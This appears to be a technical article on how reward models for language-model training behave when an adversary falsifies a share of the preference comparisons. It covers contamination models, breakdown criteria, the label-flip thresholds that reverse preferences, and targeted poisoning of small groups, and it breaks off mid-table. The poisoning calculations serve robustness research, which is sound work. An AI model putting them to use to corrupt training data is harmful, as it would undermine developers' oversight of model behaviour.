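# Robust estimation of reward models from adversarially contaminated comparisons

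## Reward models, paired comparisons and contaminated labels

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to measure how much people would like the response. Developers of language models fit reward models to paired comparisons, each of which records which of two responses to the same prompt someone preferred. They then use the scores to train a language model or to pick among its outputs. The training procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model for high reward. The third step depends on human preferences only through the reward model, so anyone who can alter the comparisons can alter the behaviour that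 the training rewards. Robust estimation is the branch of statistics that deals with data when an unknown part of it is wrong, possibly on purpose.

### How comparisons are collected

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA collected an open dataset of 40,476 comparisons. The researchers took prompts from public archives of chatbot conversations and had two of 17 language models answer each one. Three to five people then rated each pair on a six-point scale, from one response being much better to the other being much better, with no neutral option. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. The vendor Scale AI managed those who judged general, scientific and programming prompts, and the vendor Translated managed those who judged prompts in languages other than English. For each pair, the researchers kept the three ratings that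 agreed best, discarded the pair if those ratings were more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them. They treated pairs whose average rounded to zero as ties and excluded them from reward-model training.

These rules already limit what a dishonest annotator can do. When three annotators judge a pair, one of them cannot reverse the verdict of two honest colleagues who agree, because reversal requires collusion. A single annotator can still delete the comparison, either by dissenting strongly or by choosing "neither response is valid", an option that removes the pair with one vote. Most theoretical work skips this stage and counts final labels, one per comparison, so "controlling a label" in that literature means controlling the aggregated result.

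Language models can also label comparisons. According to Lambert, their preference labels perform about as well as human ones in academic experiments, but the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. They buy this data in batches from professional vendors.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to scores, one needs an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all work on reward models uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. If responses A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

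P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen. The better response is chosen 70% of the time if its reward is higher by 0.85, and 90% of the time if it is higher by 2.2. People may therefore pick the worse response even if no one has tampered with the data, and they do so more often when the rewards are closer.

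The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding a constant to every reward leaves the win probabilities unchanged. The constant can even differ between prompts, because the two responses being compared always answer the same prompt. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), also explains that the model puts all items on a single scale, which rules out cycles in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. For n items, the model has only n − 1 free parameters to describe n(n − 1)/2 separate win probabilities. If real preferences are cyclic, a fitted reward model is wrong even when the data are clean.

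Maximum likelihood fitting finds the reward function r that minimizes the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the comparisons. This loss is small when r scores the chosen response well above the rejected one. In practice, r is a language model with one extra linear layer that maps the network's internal representation at the last token to the score.

The theory mostly studies a simpler case. Let φ(s, a) be a fixed list of d numerical features of prompt s and response a, and let the reward be linear in them, r(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a), with θ an unknown vector of weights. Take a comparison between responses a⁰ and a¹, write y = 1 if the annotator chose a¹ and y = 0 otherwise, and let x = φ(s, a¹) − φ(s, a⁰) be the difference of their features. The reward difference is then θ·x, and the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

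P(y = 1 given x) = σ(θ·x).

This is logistic regression, the standard statistical model for a yes-or-no outcome, with the feature difference as its input. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, state this reduction as a proposition and build all their guarantees on it. The same model covers the older problem of ranking a fixed set of items. If each item has its own feature, the feature difference x has +1 in one place, −1 in another and zeros elsewhere, and θ is the list of scores.

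In this form, falsifying a label by reversing y has the same effect on the fit as keeping y and replacing x by −x, which amounts to swapping the two responses. Unlike an outlier in ordinary regression, which can lie far from its neighbours, a false preference label is one of the two values that an honest annotator might have given, so the altered record does not look odd by itself.

To apply the linear case to real reward models, *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) suggests treating φ as the language model with its last layer removed and θ as the weights of that layer. Training usually changes the lower layers too, which makes the features depend on the contaminated labels, and theorems that assume fixed features do not cover this effect.

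Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative to RLHF, uses the same comparisons but fits the policy to them directly, without a separate reward model. The policy is the language model seen as a distribution over responses. The third step of RLHF usually maximises expected reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from the starting policy π₀. The best policy π for that objective satisfies r(s, a) = β log(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)) + a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in a comparison, so DPO can replace the reward with β log(π/π₀) and minimise the same loss. Zhou and colleagues show that when the policy's log-probabilities are linear in the features, up to normalisation, DPO is again logistic regression on the same x, with β times the difference between the optimal and starting weights as its parameter. A contaminated label therefore enters both methods at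 the same point, but the methods differ in how an error in the estimated weights leads to bad behaviour. The bound that Zhou and colleagues prove for DPO needs the data to cover every policy in the class, while their cautious version of RLHF needs coverage only of the policy one wants to compete with.

### Models of contamination

Let ε be the global contamination rate, the fraction of all comparisons whose labels the adversary controls. This rate only partly describes the problem, since having 2% of labels reversed by accident is different from having 2% chosen by someone who has studied the dataset. Statisticians therefore also distinguish adversaries by what they know and what they may choose.

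Random flips are the mildest case, in which each label is reversed independently with the same probability ε < 1/2. If annotators prefer A with probability p, the recorded labels favour A with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). This probability is on the same side of one half as p, but its distance from one half is smaller by a factor of 1 − 2ε. With enough data, the majority of labels therefore still favours the response that annotators prefer. Chowdhury and colleagues study this setting and assume that the learner knows ε, although in practice they tune it by cross-validation. Because the distortion has a known form, a modified loss can cancel it on average.

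Huber contamination, named after the statistician Peter Huber, replaces a random fraction of the data with draws from a distribution the adversary chooses. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, write it as the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the clean distribution and Q is arbitrary. Random flips are the special case in which Q is P with every label reversed. The adversary may know P and the learning algorithm, but must fix Q before the data are drawn. A learner cannot in general estimate ε, because if Q equals P, every value of ε produces the same data distribution.

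The adversary knows more when whole annotators are corrupted. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) supposes that F out of K voters are "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing for participants who may behave in any way. These voters know the true scores, the honest votes and the algorithm, and they can coordinate. They cannot choose which pairs they compare, because the learner assigns pairs to voters before the voting starts. Earlier work had assumed weaker adversaries, dishonest voters who always reverse the honest odds.

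Adaptive label corruption removes the restriction on questions. Zhou and colleagues, who write α for ε, define an adversary that inspects the complete dataset of n comparisons, then chooses up to εn of them and sets their labels. With an equal number of labels, it can imitate any group of colluding annotators. It can also imitate any Huber adversary that changes only labels, apart from chance variation in how many points the Huber mixture replaces. It cannot change prompts or responses. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) takes as its standard the strong contamination model, which removes this limit too by letting the adversary inspect all the data points and replace up to εn of them with arbitrary ones.

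A guarantee "under Huber contamination" can refer to adversaries of very different strength, so readers have to check each paper's definition. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "Huber contamination model of human preferences" but lets an attacker inspect the data and rewrite up to εN of the N records, including their features, which is strong contamination. The "adaptive-Huber" adversary in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) also sees the whole dataset but can only add points, so "Huber" there refers to the restriction to additions and does not imply that the adversary is ignorant of the sample.

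Seeing the data often helps an adversary surprisingly little, if one counts only how the required sample size grows. In *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) note that adaptive adversaries, who see the data first, and oblivious adversaries, who commit before the data are drawn, are equally powerful against estimation of a Gaussian mean, and apparently against linear regression. But they show that testing whether a Gaussian mean is zero takes strictly more samples against an adaptive adversary for a range of small ε. The main theorem of *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) is the equivalence stated in its title. The two results are consistent because the gap in mean testing concerns how many samples the task takes, not whether it can be done.

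Random flips are still a poor substitute for an attack. They are a single, harmless choice of Q, and methods tuned to them can fail against other choices. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) tested a DPO variant whose loss cancels independent flips. The variant did well when the flips were random but lost that advantage when an attacker reversed a fixed, selected set of labels, because the cancellation relies on independence.

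### A targeted group

An adversary who can choose which comparisons to contaminate can concentrate on one subpopulation, a subset of comparisons that share some property, such as prompts on one topic or in one language, or judgements from one kind of user. The group share w is the fraction of all comparisons that belong to the subpopulation, and the local contamination rate ρ is the fraction of the subpopulation that is contaminated. If the adversary uses a fraction q of its budget ε in the group, then ρ = qε/w. Spreading the contamination evenly over the dataset gives q = w and therefore ρ = ε. Using the whole budget in the group gives ρ = ε/w, up to a maximum of 1, which is reached when w ≤ ε.

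Small groups are common in real data. In the dataset of Wang and colleagues, Chinese makes up 30.2% of the 8,063 multilingual comparisons, or about 6% of the whole dataset, and Dutch makes up about 0.5%. Contamination can also be concentrated in one group without a clever attacker. One vendor labelled the entire multilingual fifth of that dataset, so misconduct there would not have affected the English comparisons. The two vendors' ratings do differ, with those from Scale AI's annotators clustering around "better" and those from Translated's around a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is either a difference in how the vendors train people or easier prompts.

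As a running example, take a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, of which 5,000 belong to one group, so w = 5%. An adversary controls 2,000 labels, so ε = 2%. If the bad labels are spread evenly, 100 fall inside the group and 1,900 outside, so 2% of the labels are bad in both places. If all 2,000 fall in the group, its local contamination rate is ρ = 0.02/0.05 = 40%, and the other 95,000 comparisons are clean. The 40% figure assumes that the adversary relabels existing comparisons. A Huber adversary inserts new ones, which makes the group bigger. The group then holds 4,900 clean comparisons and 2,000 false ones on average, and the local rate is 29%.

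Clean annotators in the example prefer the better response 70% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.85. That rate is realistic for pairs of similar quality and somewhat pessimistic for the average pair, though the evidence comes from tiny samples. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days. They favoured the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) where they had at first called it only slightly better. If someone picks the better response with probability p each time, independently, two judgements agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 58.6% then implies p of about 0.71, and 68.0% implies 0.80.

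Because 30% of the group's honest labels prefer the worse response, an adaptive adversary, who sees the labels before choosing which to corrupt, can change more of them than a blind one. If a blind adversary takes over 2,000 of the group's comparisons and marks the worse response as preferred in each, about 600 labels stay the same. An adaptive adversary can choose 2,000 comparisons whose labels favour the better response and change them all.

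## What breakdown means when the data are binary choices

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest contaminated fraction of the data that can make its output useless. Hampel introduced the idea in 1968, and statisticians have mostly taken "useless" to mean "infinitely far off". *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) gives the usual definition for a finite sample. An adversary replaces k of the n observations with any values, and the breakdown point is the smallest k/n that lets the adversary move the estimate arbitrarily far from its original value.

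For the mean, k = 1. Moving a single observation towards infinity moves the mean towards infinity too, so the breakdown point is 1/n, which tends to 0 as the sample grows. The median stays within the range of the uncorrupted observations until about half the sample is corrupted, so its breakdown point is 1/2. No location estimator can do better if it meets the mild requirement that adding a constant to all the data adds the same constant to the estimate. Davies and Gather illustrate this limit with the six numbers 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5 + λ, 1.8 + λ and 1.3 + λ. When λ is huge, half of the sample is a distant copy of the other half, and either half could be the corrupted one. An estimate close to one half is far from the other, which is where the familiar 50% limit comes from.

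### Why the definition misleads for preference labels

An adversary who controls labels cannot move their mean arbitrarily far, because each label is 0 or 1 and changing one of n labels moves the mean by at most 1/n. Ties aside, the mean is above one half exactly when the median is 1. The mean and the median, the textbook examples of a fragile and a robust estimator, therefore agree on which of two responses is better.

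The definition also gives the highest possible breakdown point, 1, to an estimator that learns nothing and always gives every response the same score, because no data can change its scores. In the location problem, the requirement about adding a constant rules out such estimators. Davies and Gather looked for a similar requirement in logistic regression. Reversing all the labels should reverse the sign of the weights, and changing the features' units should rescale the weights to match. These conditions don't rule out an estimator whose weights are always zero, because it satisfies both.

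Excluding constant estimators by hand, which *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005) calls "pathological", does not restore the limit of 1/2, because Davies and Gather also give a reasonable estimator that depends on the data. It minimises the squared gap between label and predicted probability, plus a small penalty on large predicted log-odds. With k features, none of them redundant, it stays bounded as long as k + 1 of the original observations remain. With 10 features and 100,000 observations, it would break down only after an adversary had replaced 99,990 of them, long after the estimate had stopped being trustworthy.

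Outliers that ruin a logistic regression usually do so by shrinking its weights. In *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002) proved that adding outliers, however extreme, never makes the maximum-likelihood weights infinite if the original data overlap, meaning that no choice of weights separates the original 0s from the original 1s. Every choice of weights then misclassifies at least one original observation, and the loss on that observation would grow without limit if the weights did.

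They also proved that 2d added points can shrink the weights of d features to zero, whatever the sample size. The construction places two points far out along each feature's axis, one with each label. Any weights not close to zero then give a near-certain but wrong prediction for at least one of these points or an uncontaminated observation. That single error adds more loss than treating every observation as a coin toss, so the fitted weights end up close to zero. Statisticians call this implosion. Croux and colleagues note that it is harder to detect than explosion, because the standard errors explode along with an exploding estimate but not with an imploding one.

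Implosion can hide a real effect entirely. Chi and Scott (2018), in *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion*, added 5 and then 10 outliers to data with one relevant feature, and the fitted slope moved towards zero each time. They then added 999 irrelevant features and a penalty that sets weak weights to exactly zero. As outliers accumulated, the relevant feature became impossible to tell from the noise. Graded ratings, such as the six-point scale in NVIDIA's dataset, are no safer. Croux, Haesbroeck and Ruwet (2011), in *Robust estimation for ordinal regression*, fitted a model to 50 simulated observations in three ordered groups, and it misclassified 28% of them. Adding one badly placed observation raised that to about 66%, the rate expected from guessing.

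Penalising large weights, as developers of neural networks commonly do, makes explosion impossible but leaves implosion as easy as before. *Breakdown point of penalized logistic regression* (Dong and Guo, 2020) shows that once the weights are large enough, the penalty alone exceeds the total loss at zero weights, so the fit stays bounded under any contamination. The abstract gives the explosion breakdown point as 1, while the theorem gives 0.5. The proof supports 1, since its bound does not depend on the number of outliers, and 0.5 reflects a convention of capping breakdown points at one half. The paper also proves that replacing 2d observations can shrink the weights to zero.

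All these constructions need extreme features, which an adversary who only sets labels cannot create. Wrong labels still tend to shrink the fitted weights. *Robust Neural Network Classification via Double Regularisation* (Zetterqvist, Jörnsten and Jonasson, 2021) proves, for a single feature and unlimited data, that logistic regression underestimates the weight whenever mislabelling weakens the average association between feature and label. Mislabelling that is independent of the feature always has this effect.

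A deliberate adversary can do the opposite by relabelling the honest comparisons that go against the trend. Once they are all relabelled, the data no longer overlap and an unpenalised fit diverges to infinity. Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck cite a 1994 result by Christmann that the number of observations to replace before this happens is the same for every sensible estimator, so the classical breakdown point here depends on the dataset and not the method. It also treats an infinite estimate as a failure even when the ranking is correct. For example, if 90% of annotators prefer response A to response B, relabelling the other 10% makes the fitted reward difference infinite, but the model still correctly ranks A above B.

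Switching from rewards to win probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, does not help. The usual convention for parameters with a limited range counts an estimate as broken when contamination drives it to the edge of that range, which for a win probability is 0 or 1. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) follows this convention.

### Sign reversal and the error curve

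A more useful criterion depends on the direction of the fitted weights, not their length. Zhao, Yu and Liu (2018), in *Assessing Robustness of Classification Using an Angular Breakdown Point*, drew 100 points from each of two overlapping classes and replaced one point with an extreme outlier. Logistic regression misclassified 45% of cases, compared with about 16% for the best possible rule. The fitted weights stayed finite, so the estimator had not broken down by the classical definition, but they were at an angle of more than 90 degrees to the true weights. Zhao and colleagues define the angular breakdown point as the smallest contaminated fraction that can produce an angle of 90 degrees or more.

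Werner (2021), in *Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems*, sets a stricter condition for breakdown. Every non-zero weight must change sign, which can invert the whole predicted ranking. Werner argues that an inverted ranking is worse than a random one. This matters even more in RLHF, where random scores give training no consistent direction, but inverted scores train the language model to produce what annotators reject.

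Both definitions judge a model as a whole, but sign reversal can also be defined for a single comparison, as the fitted model preferring the response that uncontaminated annotators usually reject. In the linear case, θ·x then has opposite signs for the true and fitted weights. This can happen even when the angle between the two sets of weights is far below 90 degrees. Even a small error in direction reverses some possible comparisons. Their feature differences x are nearly perpendicular to the true weights, so their reward differences are small relative to the size of x.

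The curve of estimation error against ε also captures damage that leaves the order intact, which sign reversal misses, and it does not require deciding in advance what counts as useless. Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023) needed such a curve in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* because the distance between two rankings of the same items is bounded, so no ranking can be infinitely wrong. Their breakdown function gives, for each distance δ, the smallest contamination that can move the result by at least δ. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (2026) treats estimates of location in the same way, with a finite displacement η in place of infinity. Inverting such a function gives the largest possible error for each ε, which is how Chen and colleagues state their results under Huber contamination.

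The shape of the curve depends heavily on how much the honest voters agree. Goibert and colleagues computed it for the Kemeny ranking, the ranking that contradicts the voters on the fewest pairs on average. If voters are almost indifferent between all items, a slight change in the votes can reverse the entire ranking. If nearly all of them submit the same ranking, only a large attack has any effect. In the third case, voters are split between two rankings that differ only in the order of two neighbouring items. A small attack can swap those two items, but changing the ranking further takes a large one. They compare this to fake reviews, which can easily put a product above its close competitors.

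### Thresholds for a single pair

One pair of responses is enough to work out both criteria exactly. Suppose many annotators compare the same two responses, and honest annotators prefer the better one with probability p, where p is above 1/2. Let q be the share of recorded labels that favour the better response after contamination. Maximum likelihood sets the fitted reward difference to log(q/(1 − q)), which is positive when q is above 1/2 and negative below. If there are enough comparisons to ignore chance variation, sign reversal happens once ε is large enough to push q below 1/2.

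Random flips only shrink the distance of q from 1/2, by the factor 1 − 2ε, so the threshold is 1/2 for every p. *ROPO* (2024) proves that random flips also shrink the preference probability of DPO's best-fitting policy towards 1/2 by the same factor. Beyond ε = 1/2, the labels look like those of annotators with the opposite preference and a flip rate of 1 − ε. A flip rate can therefore be identified from data only if it is known to be below 1/2. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) states this condition for its own estimate.

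A Huber adversary does the most damage by always voting for the worse response. Then q = (1 − ε)p, which falls below 1/2 when ε exceeds 1 − 1/(2p). Under adaptive label corruption, the adversary relabels only comparisons that favour the better response, so q = p − ε and the threshold is p − 1/2.

The number of false labels needed to hide a preference depends on how they are introduced. Suppose p = 0.7 and 1,000 honest comparisons favour the better response by 700 to 300. Each false vote an adversary inserts reduces this lead of 400 by one, so a tie takes 400 insertions, or 28.6% of the resulting 1,400 votes. Each vote the adversary relabels reduces the lead by two, so 200 of the original 1,000, or 20%, are enough. Random flips change votes on both sides and partly cancel out, so a tie takes 500 of them. A better estimator would not raise any of these thresholds, because at a tie the same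 labels could have come from annotators with the opposite preference and an adversary working in the opposite direction.

| Honest preference p | True reward difference | Random flips | Huber contamination | Adaptive label corruption | Adaptive corruption that makes the fitted difference infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 50% | 9.1% | 5% | 45% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 50% | 28.6% | 20% | 30% |
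| 0.9 | 2.20 | 50% | 44.4% | 40% | 10% |

The three middle columns give the contaminated fraction at which the fitted order reverses. This fraction is smallest for close comparisons. When honest annotators split 55 to 45, an adaptive adversary needs to corrupt only one label in twenty. The last column uses the classical criterion, which defines breakdown as an infinite estimate. Under this criterion, the pair that people agree on most counts instead as the most fragile, because changing a few labels would make the choices unanimous.

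Reversing a close pair also does less harm, since the two responses are nearly equal in quality. Goibert and colleagues use this by merging items that voters barely distinguish into ties in the final ranking. In their experiments, the result was harder to attack than the Kemeny ranking and no less precise. The equivalent for a reward model would be to ignore small differences in score.

The table also shows how to read a claim that a method is "robust up to 50%". *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), for example, proves its guarantee for every flip rate below 0.5. The result is correct, but it concerns random flips. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports consistent results from training reward models on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons from Anthropic, after swapping a random share of the labels. A DeBERTa-based model still ranked more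 than 61% of pairs correctly with 30% of the labels swapped and fell to chance only at 50%. The average gap between the scores of the two responses shrank steadily as more labels were swapped.

The threshold against an adversary who picks a side approaches 50% only as p approaches 1. A share 1 − p of honest votes already goes to the worse response, so an adversary who favours that response only has to supply the remaining votes needed for a majority. Withstanding 45% adaptive corruption requires p above 0.95, which corresponds to a reward difference of more than 2.9. The repeat judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest that p is about 0.8 for an average pair, which gives thresholds of 37.5% under Huber contamination and 30% under adaptive corruption.

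The fit is wrong even below these thresholds. The next table shows the fitted reward difference for a pair with p = 0.7 as contamination grows, with any adversary favouring the worse response.

| ε | Random flips | Huber contamination | Adaptive label corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2% | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| 20% | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.32 | −0.85 |

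The estimated reward difference changes smoothly as it passes through zero. The error starts with the first false label and, under adaptive corruption, is about ε/(p(1 − p)) while ε is small. That is 4.8ε at p = 0.7 and 11ε at p = 0.9, so near-certain comparisons have the most distorted reward differences, even though their order is the last to reverse. An adversary who inflates the better response's lead causes an even larger error. At p = 0.7, relabelling 10% of the comparisons in the better response's favour raises the fitted difference from 0.85 to 1.39, and relabelling 30% makes it infinite. The error then has no finite bound unless the allowed rewards are capped.

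## How one flipped label moves a fitted reward model

For a single pair of responses, we can find the fitted reward difference by counting votes. In a model with many features, comparisons share weights, so the effect of one flipped label depends on the rest of the data. To find that effect, we first compute how the flip changes the gradient of the loss, meaning its slope with respect to each weight. We then compute how far the weights must move to bring the total gradient back to zero, where the loss is smallest.

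### The gradient shift

Take a linear reward, and let v be the features of the response recorded as chosen minus those of the rejected one. The loss on this comparison is −log σ(θ·v), and its gradient is

−(1 − σ(θ·v)) v.

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so the comparison pushes them in the direction v. The strength of the push is the probability that the model gives to the choice the annotator did not make. Flipping the label replaces v by −v, which turns the gradient into σ(θ·v) v. The difference between the two gradients is

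σ(θ·v) v + (1 − σ(θ·v)) v = v.

Flipping a label changes the push on the weights θ by an amount that does not depend on their current values. If σ is the probability the model gives the recorded choice, the flip removes a push of strength 1 − σ in one direction and adds a push of strength σ in the other, so the total change always has strength one. For example, the flip removes 0.1 and adds 0.9 when σ is 0.9, and removes 0.9 and adds 0.1 when σ is 0.1.

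Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove the same result for log-linear DPO, where DPO reduces to logistic regression. The shift is then βv, which does not depend on the weights, so a defender can calculate the size of every possible shift before training. The defence Trim-K uses these sizes to choose which comparisons to remove.

Deletions and insertions have no such constant. Deleting a comparison changes the gradient by (1 − σ(θ·v)) v, so a deletion matters most when the label contradicts the model. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two chatbots. They found that removing 2 of 57,477 votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In each removed vote, one of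 those versions had lost to a far weaker model.

The swap was easy because the leaders were nearly tied. After Huang and colleagues removed every vote involving the runner-up, they had to delete 38 votes to displace the leader. Deleting a random 1% of the votes, about 575, left the leader in place in 77 of 100 trials. On MT-bench, a smaller dataset with expert annotators and carefully designed questions, changing the leader took deleting 92 of 3,355 votes.

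If two comparisons have the same v, flipping the label of either one shifts the gradient equally, whether the model assigned the original label a high or low probability. An adversary therefore gains no special advantage by flipping labels to which the model assigned a low probability.

### From the gradient to the weights

The total gradient is zero at θ̂, the weights fitted to the clean data. Flipping a set F of labels adds the sum of their vectors v to the gradient at every value of the weights. The new fitted weights are therefore those at which the clean gradient equals minus that sum. This condition is exact, but solving it usually requires refitting the model.

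A good approximation comes from treating the clean gradient as a straight line near θ̂. Its rate of change there is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss:

H = Σ σ(θ̂·x)(1 − σ(θ̂·x)) x xᵀ,

with the sum running over all comparisons. The weights then change by approximately

Δθ ≈ −H⁻¹ Σ v, summed over the flipped comparisons.

*Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) gives the general version of this formula for classifiers, which is the inverse Hessian times the summed gradient differences. The formula also predicts how one flip affects untampered comparisons. For a pair of responses with feature difference u, the fitted reward difference changes by about −u·H⁻¹v.

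With a single pair of responses, this reduces to counting votes. If 1,000 votes split 700 to 300 and v = 1, H is 1,000 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 210. Flipping one vote for the better response lowers its fitted lead by 1/210, or 0.0048. Inserting a false vote lowers it by 0.7/210 = 0.0033, and deleting a true one by 0.3/210 = 0.0014. The initial error of 4.8ε at p = 0.7 also came from dividing by p(1 − p).

With more features, the same flip moves the fitted weights further in directions that the data rarely compare, because the gradient shift is multiplied by the inverse Hessian. Suppose 10,000 comparisons differ only by one unit of feature A, and 100 differ only by one unit of feature B. In both sets, annotators prefer the response with more of the feature 70% of the time. Each honest comparison adds curvature to the loss along the feature it tests, which limits how far a flip can move that feature's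 weight. The curvature is 2,100 along A and 21 along B, so one flip moves A's weight by 0.0005 and B's by 0.048, although it shifts the gradient equally in both cases.

Curvature is also low where the model is nearly certain, since σ(1 − σ) falls from 0.25 at a predicted probability of 50% to 0.09 at 90%. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* combines the two effects in a lower bound on the curvature of the average loss. The bound is β² times the smallest value of σ(1 − σ) times the smallest eigenvalue of the average of v vᵀ. That eigenvalue is the coverage constant ξ, which reappears in the guarantees for feature-based reward models.

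The approximation is accurate for a few flips and gets worse as the weights move. The Hessian of the logistic loss does not depend on the labels, so the only error comes from the change in curvature between the old fit and the new one. For the pair with p = 0.7, relabelling 10% of the comparisons to favour the worse response lowers the better response's lead from 0.85 to 0.41, while the formula gives 0.37. The lead reaches zero at 20%, but the formula gives 17.8%. The formula is much less accurate when an adversary inflates the lead, because the curvature vanishes as the labels become unanimous. Relabelling 30% in favour of the better response makes them unanimous, so the true lead is infinite, but the formula gives 2.28.

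Deleting a comparison also removes its term from the Hessian, which adds a further error. Huang and colleagues describe a correction, which matters most for comparisons with high leverage, meaning those that supply much of the curvature in their own direction. Their influence formula for logistic regression contains an extra factor of p(1 − p) that does not follow from the general formula earlier in the paper. The reversals they report are still sound, because they refitted the ranking without the selected votes each time. They also warn of masking, in which several votes matter jointly although none seems influential alone. Their method can therefore prove that a ranking is fragile, by finding a reversal, but cannot prove that it is robust.

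### How many flips an adversary needs

The exact condition also limits what an adversary can achieve. Let θ† be the weights that the adversary wants the learner to fit, and g† the gradient of the clean loss at θ†. Training on the altered data gives θ† only if the shifts from the flipped labels add up to −g†. Yang and colleagues assume that every response's feature vector has length at most 1. A difference of two such vectors has length at most 2, and one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β. The number of flips must therefore be at least

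‖g†‖ / (2β).

If the adversary accepts a remaining gradient of length τ at θ†, the bound becomes (‖g†‖ − τ)/(2β). For a linear reward model, 1 replaces β. The loss is a sum over comparisons, so g† grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, and the bound is a fixed fraction of the labels.

The bound is tight for a single pair of responses. With 1,000 comparisons, p = 0.7 and a target reward difference of zero, the model at the target predicts 500 wins for the better response. The data contain 700, so the gradient has length 200. Each flip shifts the gradient by exactly 1, so the adversary needs 200 flips, or 20% of the comparisons, which matches the threshold found by counting votes.

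This bound is not a reason to count a small β as a defence. Yang and colleagues remark that a smaller β makes each flip weaker, so cancelling a fixed g† may take more flips. But g† also changes with β. Apart from the penalty on the weights, it contains the same factor β, which cancels in the ratio.

With many features, the bound is usually too generous to the adversary, because it treats all the shifts as pointing the same way. Yang and colleagues give two conditions that take their directions into account. Either one is enough to ensure that no set of K flips brings the remaining gradient down to τ:

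- ‖g†‖ − τ > √K ‖V‖, where V is the matrix whose columns are the shift vectors of all the comparisons, and ‖V‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.
- (‖g†‖ − τ)² > B²(K + μK(K − 1)), where B is the length of the longest shift and μ is the largest absolute cosine between any two shifts.

Under the second condition, K perpendicular shifts (μ = 0) add up to a length of at most B√K, and K parallel shifts (μ = 1) to at most BK. Real preference data can be close to the parallel case. Yang and colleagues measured μ = 0.81 in a random subset of 401 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. At that value, ten flips could shift the gradient by up to 9.1B, close to the 10B limit for parallel shifts. In a subset of the same size that they selected for dissimilar comparisons, μ was 0.26 and the limit was 5.8B. The two most similar comparisons determine μ, so even one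 near-duplicate pair in a large dataset brings the limit close to BK.

The first condition avoids that problem but helps only when the comparisons spread over many directions. If they spread evenly over d directions and all shifts have length B, ‖V‖ is B√(n/d). The limit on the shift from K = εn flips is then nB√(ε/d), compared with nBε from adding up the lengths. The first condition therefore gives a smaller limit only when d exceeds 1/ε, which is 50 directions at a contamination rate of 2%.

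Each of these limits applies to a single target θ†. An adversary who only wants the model to prefer a certain bad response can choose among many sets of weights, and a defender would have to rule out all of them. The defender also lacks the clean labels needed to calculate g†. If the remaining gradient is at most τ, the distance between the fitted weights and θ† is at most τ divided by the smallest curvature. To show that an adversary cannot come within a distance δ of θ†, a defender can set τ to the largest curvature times δ and show that the remaining gradient must exceed τ.

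### How damage crosses groups

The term −u·H⁻¹v determines whether false labels in one group affect another. In the running example, the adversary flips 2,000 of the group's 5,000 labels. Suppose that a single weight describes the reward difference between the better and the worse response in every comparison.

If the group has its own weight, only its 5,000 labels determine that weight. The attack reduces the number of those labels favouring the better response from 3,500 to 1,500, so the group's fitted win rate for that response falls from 70% to 30%, while the rate for the other 95,000 comparisons stays at 70%. If everyone shares one weight, the attack reduces the total number of labels favouring the better response from 70,000 to 68,000, and the fitted rate falls to 68% for every group.

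Many models lie between these extremes. One common design has a shared weight plus an offset b for the group, with a penalty on large offsets. The middle row of the table uses this design, with a penalty of 500b² added to the summed loss.

| Model | Fitted win rate in the targeted group | Fitted win rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
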